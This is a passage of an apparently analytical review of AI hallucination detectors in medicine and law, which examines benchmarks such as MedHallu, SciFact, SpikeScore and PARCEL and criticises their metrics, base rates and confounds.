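- PubMedBERT trained on SciFact: 0.71 to 0.90

The 106 claims are enough to show that the classifier lost most of its accuracy, since even 0.63 is far below 0.977, but too few to rank the three versions of DeBERTa. Training on HaluEval first did better than training on SciFact alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

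### What changed besides the field

The move from HaluEval to SciFact replaced general text with biomedical text, but it also changed other things. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinated responses, while SciFact predates ChatGPT. HaluEval items include a prompt, but SciFact pairs have only a claim and its evidence. The label "hallucinated" means in HaluEval that ChatGPT wrote the response under instructions to get it wrong, and in SciFact that an abstract contradicts the claim.

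These differences matter because the classifier may never have learned to compare a response with its source. Chundru and Biswas tested this by deleting the source text from the HaluEval test items and rerunning the classifier.

| HaluEval task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |

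Chundru and Biswas read the overall drop, from 0.91 to 0.82 without the source, as confirmation that the classifier reasons from the source. That is a fair reading for summaries, where the F1 without the source is not far above the 0.67 that flagging everything would give. It is hard to accept for question answering, where the classifier was almost as accurate without the source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the planted answers contain implausible names and numbers. Another possible explanation is style. The faithful responses are reference answers and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones, so a classifier can do well by telling the two kinds of writing apart.

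Neither skill helps on SciFact, where a contradicted claim can be plausible and there is no ChatGPT style to detect. A classifier that had learned to pass text resembling HaluEval's reference answers might well flag every scientific claim, but it might equally flag every claim about geography presented in SciFact's format. An easy control would be to test the same classifier on general-knowledge claims paired with encyclopaedia passages. If it failed there too, the field would not be the cause. Without that control, the experiment is good evidence that a high score on HaluEval does not carry over to a different dataset, but weaker evidence that biomedicine caused the classifier to fail.

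Differences in base rates, meaning the share of answers that are hallucinated, also make fields hard to compare. In *HalluScan*, the base rate is 93% on "scientific" questions, 74% on open-domain ones and 2.5% on commonsense ones. For each pair of sets, the paper chooses detectors' cut-offs on one and measures F1 on the other. Cut-offs from the scientific set gave an F1 of 0.82 on the open-domain set and 0.06 on the commonsense set, close to the 0.85 and 0.05 that flagging every answer would give. Even within the scientific set, the F1 was 0.85, below the 0.96 from flagging everything. The scores follow the base rates and are almost no evidence of whether detection transfers, as *HalluScan* itself largely concedes.

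AUROC avoids this problem in principle, but only if both classes are large enough. Only 5 of the 200 answers in the commonsense set are hallucinated, so the best detector's AUROC of 0.932 on that set depends on how it ranked those five. The "scientific" set is TruthfulQA, whose questions are about popular misconceptions, so its results don't show how a detector would handle a research abstract.

### Probes that read a model's internal state

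A cleaner test would keep the task and the source of the answers the same and change only the subject. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) come close in *When Answers Stray from Questions*. They trained probes on answers to three general question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested them on answers to the biomedical set BioASQ. The same model wrote the answers in both cases. The probes work closed-book, meaning they have no source text to check the answers against.

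One of them was SAPLMA, an established probe that reads the model's state at the end of an answer. The other was their own design. Let q be the model's state after the question and a its state after the answer, both long lists of numbers. Their probe reads

v = a − (a · q / ‖q‖²) q,

which is the part of the answer state that is perpendicular to the question state. The reasoning is that the subject of a question affects the answer state mainly along the direction of q, so subtracting that direction should remove much of what differs between trivia and biomedicine. Their measurements on two models agree with this. At every layer, the shift between the general and biomedical sets was largest along q and smallest in v.

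The figures below are AUROCs on BioASQ.

| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Perpendicular probe, trained on BioASQ | Perpendicular probe, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

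SAPLMA's results support the view that detectors fail outside their field, and they avoid most of the confounds in the SciFact experiment. On Qwen3 14B, the SAPLMA probe went from useful to nearly worthless when its training data came from general questions. The perpendicular probe lost only about two points on each model. How well a detector transfers therefore depends heavily on what it takes as input, and a drop as large as SAPLMA's is avoidable.

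The perpendicular probe may owe part of its success to recognizing hard questions. On Qwen3 14B, a probe that used only the question state had an AUROC of 0.711 on BioASQ. Because it had no information about the answer, it can only have ranked the questions by how likely the model was to get them wrong. That ranking can help decide which answers a doctor should review, but it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Subtracting the question direction mattered less on the larger model. On Qwen3 14B, a probe that used the question and answer states together, without the subtraction, scored 0.699, well below the perpendicular probe's 0.767. On Qwen3 30B, the scores were 0.761 and 0.775.

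Yao and colleagues also ran SINdex, a method related to semantic entropy that samples ten answers to each question and isn't trained on data from any field. On BioASQ its AUROC ranged from 0.729 to 0.814, slightly above the transferred perpendicular probe on every model. The failure to transfer is thus a problem for trained detectors in particular. An untrained method like SINdex avoids it, but needs ten extra answers per question and still misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

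Probes seem to transfer between models more easily than between subjects. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on text from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. They take this as a sign that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that do not depend on which model wrote the text. SAPLMA's drop on BioASQ suggests that such features can still depend on the subject.

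### Hallucination neurons

Earlier research found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict hallucinations on trivia questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict errors across more fields, including law.

Their procedure had four steps:

1. They gave a model 1,000 questions from each of six fields and marked each answer right or wrong.
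2. For every neuron j they computed a contribution, cⱼ = aⱼ × ‖wⱼ‖, where aⱼ is how strongly the neuron fires and wⱼ holds the weights through which it affects the rest of the model.
3. For each field they fitted a logistic regression that predicts errors from these contributions, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that remain are the field's "hallucination neurons".
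4. They tested each field's classifier on all six fields.

The same experiment on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave an average AUROC of 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. The gap was at least 0.16 for every model. The table gives the averages over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
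| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

A classifier trained on legal questions had an AUROC of 0.796 on law, while one trained on general questions had 0.582. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that hallucination has no universal signature inside a model and that each field needs its own detector.

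This conclusion is premature because the six fields are also six different tasks. The general set is open trivia, and the science set consists of grade-school questions. In the legal set, CaseHOLD, the model picks the holding of a cited case from several statements. In the financial set, it labels a sentence about a company as positive, negative or neutral. In the moral set, it judges right and wrong, and in the code set, it decides whether a function has a security flaw. Every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, although few people would say a model hallucinates when it mislabels the tone of a financial headline. The experiment therefore measures transfer between tasks at least as much as transfer between fields.

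The partial transfer between fields fits this reading. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields require structured logical inference. But both fields were also tested with multiple-choice questions, so a classifier could transfer because it detects uncertainty between the listed options. Testing with multiple-choice questions on medicine and history would distinguish between the two explanations.

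Some classifiers did worse than chance. On the model Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually scored right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute such cases to neurons that have opposite roles in different fields. When the answers are yes or no, a simpler explanation is possible. If a model says "yes, there is a flaw" too often, most of its errors on code will be yeses, and a classifier can predict them by detecting a yes. On moral questions, where the yeses may mostly be right, the same classifier would usually be wrong. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 items.

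Two further results weaken the claim that each field has its own mechanism. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds, and the overlap between the selected sets of neurons (the number in common divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.467. If two runs on the same legal questions select such different neurons, a difference between the legal and scientific sets is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. They also switched the selected neurons off or amplified them up to threefold, and the rate of wrong answers changed by less than half a percentage point. The neurons accompany errors, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause them. Whatever the cause, the general classifier's score of 0.582 is still too poor for legal use.

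### SpikeScore, a detector designed to transfer

If trained detectors fail because they rely on cues specific to one field, a detector might do better with a cue that holds across fields. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether a model's answer stays consistent under further questioning. A model tends to contradict itself later in the conversation if its answer was wrong, and mostly keeps to its answer if it was right.

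Their method, SpikeScore, continues the conversation with follow-up prompts until there are 20 answers, counting the original. SAPLMA scores every answer for signs of hallucination. If s₁, s₂, ..., s₂₀ are the scores, then

SpikeScore = max over k of | sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁ |.

The absolute value in the formula is large when the score jumps at one turn and falls back at the next. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 give 1.4, while a steady climb through 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives zero. SAPLMA's scores may be too high or too low in an unfamiliar field, but if the error is constant, it cancels out, which may partly explain why the method transfers.

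Deng and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on five others. The SAPLMA probe alone averaged an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58, depending on the model, while SpikeScore, which is built on the same probe, averaged 0.75 to 0.79. Semantic entropy, which needs no labelled errors, averaged 0.62 to 0.67, so an untrained method again beat an ordinary probe outside the probe's training data. ICR Probe, a competing method designed for transfer, averaged about 0.74, and SpikeScore beat it by at most 0.01 on the two smaller models.

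They also derive a lower bound on how well SpikeScore separates wrong answers from right ones. It rests on three regularities that they observed in a pooled test set. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of SpikeScore for right answers. For wrong answers, the mean was more than 2μ and the standard deviation at most 2.5σ, and σ itself was at most 0.2μ. Take one wrong and one right answer at random and let D be the difference between their scores. Then

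- the mean of D is more than μ;
- the variance of D is at most σ² + (2.5σ)² = 7.25σ², which is at most 0.29μ²;
- by Cantelli's inequality, P(D > 0) ≥ μ² / (μ² + 0.29μ²) = 1/1.29 ≈ 0.775.

Ignoring ties, P(D > 0) is the AUROC, so the bound means the AUROC is at least 0.775 wherever the three regularities hold. They do not hold everywhere, even for Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Deng and colleagues observed them. Training on CommonsenseQA gave that model an average AUROC of 0.745 over the five test sets, so at least one set was below 0.775 and the regularities could not all have held there. The bound describes the pooled data, and a hospital would need to check the three conditions on its own labelled clinical notes before relying on it.

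SpikeScore's six datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics, and none comes from medicine or law. In a further test, Deng and colleagues trained on conversational questions and tested on RAGTruth with retrieved documents, where SpikeScore had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for SAPLMA. Because the task changed substantially between training and testing, this result makes it less likely that trained detectors must always fail on unfamiliar data. The test doesn't show whether a model questioned about a wrong drug dose would waver as it does when questioned about a wrong trivia answer.

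### CHECK and transfer within medicine

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for a transferred detector in a specialist field. Its system, CHECK, compares answers with a database of clinical trials and also has a classifier that works without the database. The classifier runs a finished answer through five open language models and records, word by word, how uncertain each model is and how much the models disagree. The idea is that independently trained models will tend to agree on a true statement, while at least some of them will give a fabricated one a low probability.

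Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained the classifier on answers to questions about clinical trials, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out answers of the same kind. When they applied it to descriptions of diseases based on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government database of biomedical concepts, the AUROC was 0.96, without the loss seen between HaluEval and SciFact.

However, moving from clinical trials to disease descriptions is a much smaller shift. Both sets use medical vocabulary, and the measurements come from the same five models. Statements in both sets are wrong if they contradict medical fact, so one of the three kinds of domain shift, a change in what counts as an error, is almost absent. A classifier could pass this test and still fail on a court opinion, or on a patient's record where the true statement is medically unusual.

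The errors in the disease set were also easy to find. GPT-4o wrote a correct paragraph for each question and then a false version, after being told to include clear errors that a medical professional would recognize. A false paragraph can contain several errors, and a detector needs to catch only one. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues split the paragraphs into single claims, the classifier's AUROC was 0.90 on clinical trials and 0.76 on diseases. The classifier therefore did lose accuracy between two areas of medicine when it judged single claims, and a clinician who wants to know which statement is wrong would need judgments at that level. The researchers suggest that splitting and relabelling the claims with language models introduced errors, which could account for some of the drop.

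The training data may also contain a shortcut. A model wrote most of the correct examples using a summary of the trial and most of the hallucinated ones using only the trial's title, so a classifier can separate them partly by how specific they are. The results on diseases suggest that the classifier learned more than that, since GPT-4o's false paragraphs keep the length and style of the true ones.

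CHECK's other main results do not measure transfer. Its AUROC of 0.95 on US medical licensing questions and its accuracy of 98.4% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, appear to come from classifiers trained on examples from those same sets. GPT-4o had again written the false versions for HealthBench, and it was right 96.2% of the time when simply asked whether each text contained a hallucination.

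The paragraph-level results also conceal a change that the AUROC cannot register.

| | Clinical trials | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs in the test | 454 | 140 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With the same cut-off, the classifier flagged paragraphs much more readily on the new set, catching nearly all the false ones but also flagging one in five true ones. DeBERTa also flagged far too much on SciFact, but its ranking became much worse there, while the classifier's ranking held up on the new set. If 5% of paragraphs were false, about 46% of the classifier's flags would be right at its rates on the earlier set, and about 20% at its rates on the new one. A hospital that adopted the classifier because of its AUROC would have to reset the cut-off using its own labelled text. That takes far fewer examples than training a new detector,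 but someone with medical knowledge still has to label them.

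## The view that a strong general model is enough once it has the source

A second view is that hospitals and law firms can give a strong general model the source document together with the statement and ask whether the document supports it. They then don't need to build a detector or adjust one to their own texts. A model that has the source only has to read it carefully, and doesn't need to know already what a particular trial found or a particular court decided. General models have also learned to read by training on far more text than any single field contains.

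If this view is right, supplying the source should raise accuracy sharply, and extra training on the field's texts should add little. AI judges should also do about as well on medical and legal text as on general text. MedHallu tests the first two predictions in medicine, because it scores the same judges with and without the source. PARCEL, a newer benchmark, tests how well AI judges can tell whether a court opinion supports a claim about it.

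### How MedHallu plants its errors

MedHallu takes its 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, which turns research articles into questions. The question usually comes from the article's title, the correct answer is the conclusion of its abstract, and the source is the rest of the abstract. Experts had annotated 1,000 of the questions, and the other 9,000 are a random selection from the part of PubMedQA that machines labelled. Language models then wrote and filtered a wrong answer for each question:

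1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, reads the question, the correct answer and the abstract, and writes a wrong answer that resembles the correct one. Its length must be within 10% of the correct answer's.
2. Three filter models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B) see both answers without the abstract, and each picks the one that looks more accurate. The wrong answer passes if at least one model picks it.
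3. An entailment classifier checks that the wrong answer H does not simply restate the correct answer G. It computes E = min(score that H implies G, score that G implies H), and H passes only if E is below 0.75.
4. If H fails either check, GPT-4o mini writes feedback on what gave it away and the generator tries again, up to five attempts in all. If every attempt fails, the pipeline keeps the one most similar to the correct answer and labels it easy.

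An answer that fooled all three filter models is "hard", one that fooled two is "medium" and one that fooled only one is "easy". The tiers are roughly equal in size. *MedHallu* also mentions a stricter rule that an answer must fool a majority of the filter models, but that rule would leave only the failed attempts from step 4 in the easy tier.

The generator could choose among four kinds of error. In 76% of the answers it misread the question, and in only 0.5% it invented evidence. The rest leave out essential information or describe a false biological mechanism. Some of the examples given for these categories are true statements. One answers the question of how penicillin treats strep throat with "Penicillin kills bacteria", which counts as hallucinated because it is incomplete. The entailment check cannot remove such answers because, although the full answer implies the short one, the reverse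 is not true, so E is low and the answer passes. The instructions to the judges list incompleteness as a kind of hallucination, but a judge that can determine only whether the sentence is true will mislabel it. As the judge, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 54% of the incomplete answers and 77% of those with invented evidence.

### The effect of supplying the abstract

Each judge saw one answer at a time and returned 1 for hallucinated or 0 for factual. Every judge in the table had a higher F1 with the abstract than without it.

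| Judge | All items, no abstract | All items, abstract | Hard items, no abstract | Hard items, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.852 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.515 | 0.838 | 0.347 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.676 | 0.556 | 0.661 |

Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, did better with the abstract than GPT-4o did without it. Access to the source therefore mattered more than the strength of the model, at least above a certain size, since Qwen2.5-3B gained little from the abstract.

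About half of the answers are hallucinated. The exact share was 49.4% in the sample that *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (2026) drew from MedHallu. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have an F1 of about 0.67. Without the abstract, GPT-4o was only slightly above that floor and every other judge was below it. A judge below the floor may still be informative, however, because F1 penalizes a cautious judge heavily for the errors it misses. Recall and the false-alarm rate separate caution from ignorance. With precision P and half of the answers hallucinated,

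recall r = F1 × P / (2P − F1), and false-alarm rate f = r(1 − P) / P.

Adding the abstract raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.723 to 0.882 and its recall from 0.75 to 0.87, and lowered its false-alarm rate from 0.29 to 0.12. Without the abstract, Qwen2.5-3B had a precision of 0.495 and an F1 of 0.606, which gives a recall of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.80. It flagged about four in five answers, whether they were right or wrong. *MedHallu* cites this F1 as evidence that small models can outperform larger ones at this task, but the model got that score by flagging most of the answers.

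Even with the abstract, most of GPT-4o's flags would be false alarms in routine use. If 5% of answers were hallucinated, 28% of its flags would be right, up from 12% without the abstract. Some of the false alarms may come from the design of PubMedQA, in which the correct answer is the conclusion the article's researchers drew, but the judge sees only the background, methods and results. For example, one correct answer about leaf cells in the lace plant calls the work "the first report" of its kind, which no judge could confirm from the results alone.

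Two of the hard items show why the abstract helps. The first is whether routine laboratory markers can distinguish alcoholic from non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. The planted answer is that red-cell volume and the ratio of two liver enzymes help considerably, but the study concluded that these markers reflect the severity of the disease and not its cause. The second is whether visual loss from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. The planted answer is that it is permanent unless treatment begins in childhood, but the study found that older people who lost the sight of their good eye could recover vision in the lazy one. Both planted answers are close to conventional teaching, so a well-informed judge without the abstract has good reason to accept them.

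The wording of the correct answers may also exaggerate the benefit of supplying the abstract. One of them compares patients with "w-d and l-d HCCs", two groups of liver tumours, although the question mentions only the first group. A judge without the abstract may reject a correct answer because it refers to groups or measurements missing from the question. Supplying the abstract would prevent that false alarm without making the judge better at finding errors.

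Differences in wording might also let a judge pick out the planted answers without understanding them. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a simple measure of word overlap has an AUROC of 0.71 on MedHallu. That result is hard to interpret because the formula compares the planted answer with the correct one, and MedHallu's judges never see the two together. The paper also attributes the planted answers to GPT-4, although Qwen2.5-14B wrote them.

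Other tests that supply the source also suggest that medicine is not especially hard for a general judge. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on several benchmarks. Its accuracy was 88.2% on PubMedQA and 90.8% on CovidQA, a set of questions about coronavirus research, compared with 83.0% on the general benchmark HaluEval. It was lowest on FinanceBench (63.2%), which asks about company filings, and DROP (67.0%), which uses general passages but often requires counting or arithmetic. The kind of reasoning a question required seems to have mattered more than whether its vocabulary was medical.

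### Difficulty tiers that depend on the judges

The low scores on hard items partly result from how MedHallu selected those items. Suppose the three filter models had no medical knowledge and guessed at random on every pair of answers. One wrong answer in eight would fool all three and enter the hard tier, even though it was no subtler than the rest. If the same guesses also counted as the models' test results, all three would score zero on the hard tier.

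Models do not guess at random, so one that mistook a false answer for a correct one during filtering will often do so again. MedHallu also scores its three filter models as judges. Without the abstract, the F1 of each fell by 0.33 to 0.35 between the easy and hard tiers, the three largest drops among the ten general models. The F1 of GPT-4o, which was not a filter, fell by 0.22. GPT-4o may still have been at a disadvantage, since it probably makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o mini.

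The filtering also probably exaggerates how much the abstract helps judges. The filter models worked without the abstract, so the pipeline kept answers that were deceptive without it and rewrote the others. On an unfiltered set of the same generator's errors, judges without the abstract would probably do better, and adding it would help less. Gemma-2 9B, one of the filters, gained more from the abstract than any other general model, at 0.323. GPT-4o's gain of 0.140 is a better estimate of the abstract's contribution, though probably still too high.

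*MedHallu* also examined what makes a wrong answer convincing. For this analysis, the generator wrote 50 wrong answers to each question, and an entailment model grouped those with the same meaning. Answers within a group tended to either all fool the judges or all fail, which suggests that the judges responded to meaning more than to phrasing. Groups that fooled the judges were slightly closer to the correct answer (average cosine similarity of 0.715, compared with 0.696). One question was whether a well-differentiated form of liver cancer is clinically an early cancer, and the study behind the question found that it is not. The false answer that it is early because of its small size fooled the judges. The same conclusion with "high histological grade" as the reason, which is self-contradictory because well-differentiated tumours are low-grade, did not.

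Newer models probably do better than these figures suggest. MedHallu is now part of *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a suite of medical tests for language models. The entry for version 4.0.0 in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* covers 13 models on 2,000 items and marks the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The label alone does not show how well those models would do without the abstract.

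### The option to answer "not sure"

MedHallu also tested its judges with a third possible answer, "not sure". The F1 scores below are from tests without the abstract, and the third column covers only the answers on which the judge gave a verdict.

| Judge | F1 when forced to decide | F1 with "not sure" available | Share decided, no abstract | Share decided, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.795 | 33.9% | 95.2% |
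| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.762 | 27.9% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.515 | 0.614 | 37.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.517 | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 0.619 | 0.585 | 69.7% | 95.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.484 | 0.488 | 99.7% | 99.4% |

GPT-4o's F1 rose by about six points, but it decided only 339 of the 1,000 answers and left the other 661 for someone else to check. A judge that skips the difficult answers will usually have a higher F1 on the rest, so the increase is not evidence that GPT-4o judged any answer better. A fair comparison would use the verdicts GPT-4o gave on the same 339 answers when it had to decide every one.

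GPT-4o declined to judge two thirds of the answers without the abstract but only one in twenty with it, so it has some ability to recognize when it lacks the information to decide. Llama-3.1-8B seems to lack that ability, since it judged almost every answer in both conditions and missed most of the errors without the abstract. When GPT-4o had the abstract, the option to decline slightly reduced its F1, from 0.877 to 0.849.

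Adding a "not sure" option can also change the verdicts a judge does give. With the option, GPT-4o mini still gave a verdict on 98.4% of answers, but it flagged answers much more readily. Its recall rose from 0.50 to 0.66 and its precision fell from 0.77 to 0.67. A hospital that added the option to its prompt would need to measure the judge's false-alarm rate again.

### General models and medically tuned models

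*MedHallu* concludes that general models are better at detecting medical hallucinations than models with extra medical training. Its averages cover nine general models and four medical ones. They leave out GPT-4o because it is much larger than the medical models, which have seven or eight billion parameters. The printed averages for the general models are slightly lower than those recomputed from the individual scores.

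| Average F1 | All items, no abstract | Hard items, no abstract | All items, abstract | Hard items, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models, as printed | 0.533 | 0.412 | 0.784 | 0.716 |
| General models, recomputed | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.789 | 0.721 |
| Medical models | 0.522 | 0.449 | 0.660 | 0.620 |

The correction slightly strengthens the conclusion, but the evidence from tests without the abstract is still weak. The four general models with seven to nine billion parameters average 0.526, compared with 0.522 for the medical models. On hard items, the medical group outscores even the full general group.

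The medical group's lead on hard items probably doesn't come from deeper medical knowledge, because the ranking on those items partly favors judges that flag indiscriminately. Two of the four models, OpenBioLLM and BioMistral, had precisions of 0.490 and 0.518 without the abstract, close to what random flagging would give. A judge that flags almost at random has about the same F1 on hard items as on easy ones, because its flags have little to do with the answer. Llama3-Med42, which flagged few correct answers, had the lowest F1 of any judge on hard items, at 0.264.

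With the abstract, the general models lead the medical models by 0.129 in F1. Much of that lead comes from OpenBioLLM, the only judge whose F1 fell when it received the source. Excluding OpenBioLLM would raise the medical average to 0.739 and cut the lead to about 0.05. OpenBioLLM's F1 fell from 0.484 to 0.424 because it flagged fewer answers overall, even though it became slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Without the abstract, it flagged 48% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, so it could not tell them apart. With the abstract, it flagged 34% and 26%.

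*MedHallu* suggests that the medical models gained less from the abstract because they already had the relevant knowledge. If so, they should have scored higher on average than the general models when neither group had the abstract, but they did not. More likely, some of them were poor at following the instructions or using a long prompt.

MedHallu's judges include a model and a version of it with further medical training, which allows a fairer comparison. According to the published model description, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, the developers started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 410,000 biomedical instructions, then on more than 100,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers. The lab's metadata identify the starting point as the instruction-tuned version, which MedHallu also tested. Any difference between the two judges should therefore come from the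 additional training.

| Judge | Abstract | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.522 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| UltraMedical | No | 0.619 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.797 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| UltraMedical | Yes | 0.773 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The last column is zero for a judge that flags right and wrong answers equally often, and 1 for a perfect judge. Without the abstract, UltraMedical's F1 was almost ten points higher, but the last column hardly differed. The medical training made the model flag more answers overall, but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. With the abstract, the medical version did worse on both measures. The same training had raised the model's score on MultiMedQA, a collection of medical question sets, from 71.4 to 76.8, but it did not make the model a better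 judge.

*MedHallu* repeated the experiment on two smaller sets of 1,000 questions, one with wrong answers from Gemma-2 9B and the other with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-14B. On both sets, UltraMedical again had the higher F1 without the abstract and the lower F1 with it, but on the Qwen2.5-14B set the difference with the abstract was smaller than the variation between runs. The general group's lead with the abstract also depended on the setup. It was only 0.033 on the Gemma-2 9B set, where the two groups included somewhat different models.

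Medical training does not always make a judge worse. When given the abstract, Llama3-Med42 had a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.13. The gap between the two was slightly larger than Llama-3.1-8B's, even though Llama3-Med42 is based on the earlier Llama 3. The results therefore support only a narrower conclusion than the one in *MedHallu*. Further training on medical texts and questions is an unreliable way to improve a judge, and it helps much less than supplying the source. None of these medical models was trained specifically to detect errors, which developers can do with labelled collections such as MedHal.

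### PARCEL: does the court opinion support the claim?

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL to test the checking of legal claims against a supplied source. Its claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to explain its relevance. A typical one is "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A hurried reader may rely on the note without opening the case, so a wrong note can mislead a court even when the case is real.

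Demir and Canbaz collected 85 briefs from the New York State Court of Appeals and used Gemini 3 Flash (preview) to extract more than 700 parentheticals. They removed direct quotations and simple factual notes, which left 180 examples. A language model then used these as a guide to write 849 supported claims about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. Some claims state a holding, while others give the court's reasoning, its treatment of an earlier case, or the facts.

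The model was then given the full decision and altered the supported claims to create two kinds of unsupported claim: refuted claims, which the decision contradicts, and absent claims, which it neither confirms nor contradicts. Demir and Canbaz label absent claims "not found".

| Kind of claim | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Entity swap | Replaces a name or statute with another from the same decision |
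| Refuted | Logic reversal | Reverses the outcome, for example from "affirmed" to "reversed" |
| Refuted | Scope contradiction | Changes a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" |
| Refuted | Authority swap | Attributes the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse |
| Absent | Phantom citation | Adds a relevant precedent that the decision never cites |
| Absent | Unaddressed argument | Has the court decline to consider an argument that it never discussed |
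| Absent | Missing detail | Adds a plausible fact, such as the length of a sentence |

The finished set has 3,396 claims, of which half are refuted, a quarter are supported and a quarter are absent. Seven general models received each claim with the full decision and short instructions, but no examples, and chose one of the three labels.

Accuracy alone treats all mistakes as equal, but a lawyer would usually suffer more from an unsupported claim that the judge accepts than from a sound claim that it questions. Demir and Canbaz therefore measure the false entailment rate, the share of unsupported claims that a judge labels as supported. If y is the correct label and ŷ the judge's label,

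FER = P(ŷ = supported | y = refuted or absent).

They also calculate it separately for refuted and absent claims.

| Judge | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.97 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
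| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Average | 0.91 | 4.3% | 15.4% |

On average, the judges accepted 15.4% of the absent claims but only 4.3% of the refuted ones. A judge can refute a claim by finding one sentence that contradicts it, but it has to consider the whole opinion to establish that a claim is absent. One weak model, Llama-3.3-70B, accounts for part of the gap. Without it, the average for absent claims is 9.9%. The gap nearly disappears for Gemini 3 Flash, so not all general models have this difficulty with absent claims.

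Among the refuted claims, authority swaps were the hardest to label, with an average accuracy of 0.86 compared with 0.97 for scope contradictions. A swapped claim uses words that appear in the document, and the AI judge has to notice that they come from a dissent. Even Gemini 3 Flash mislabeled 14% of these claims, while GLM-4.7 mislabeled 2%. Authority swaps are a specifically legal error, since a dissent has no binding force, but GLM-4.7's result suggests that a general model can detect them without legal fine-tuning.

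Average accuracy was lowest on phantom citations, at 0.72, again partly because Llama-3.3-70B got only 24% of them right. The other six models averaged 0.83, about the same as for unaddressed arguments. A law firm could catch most phantom citations without a better judge by using a program that searches the opinion for the name of the precedent and flags the claim if the name is missing.

### How far to trust the 0.97

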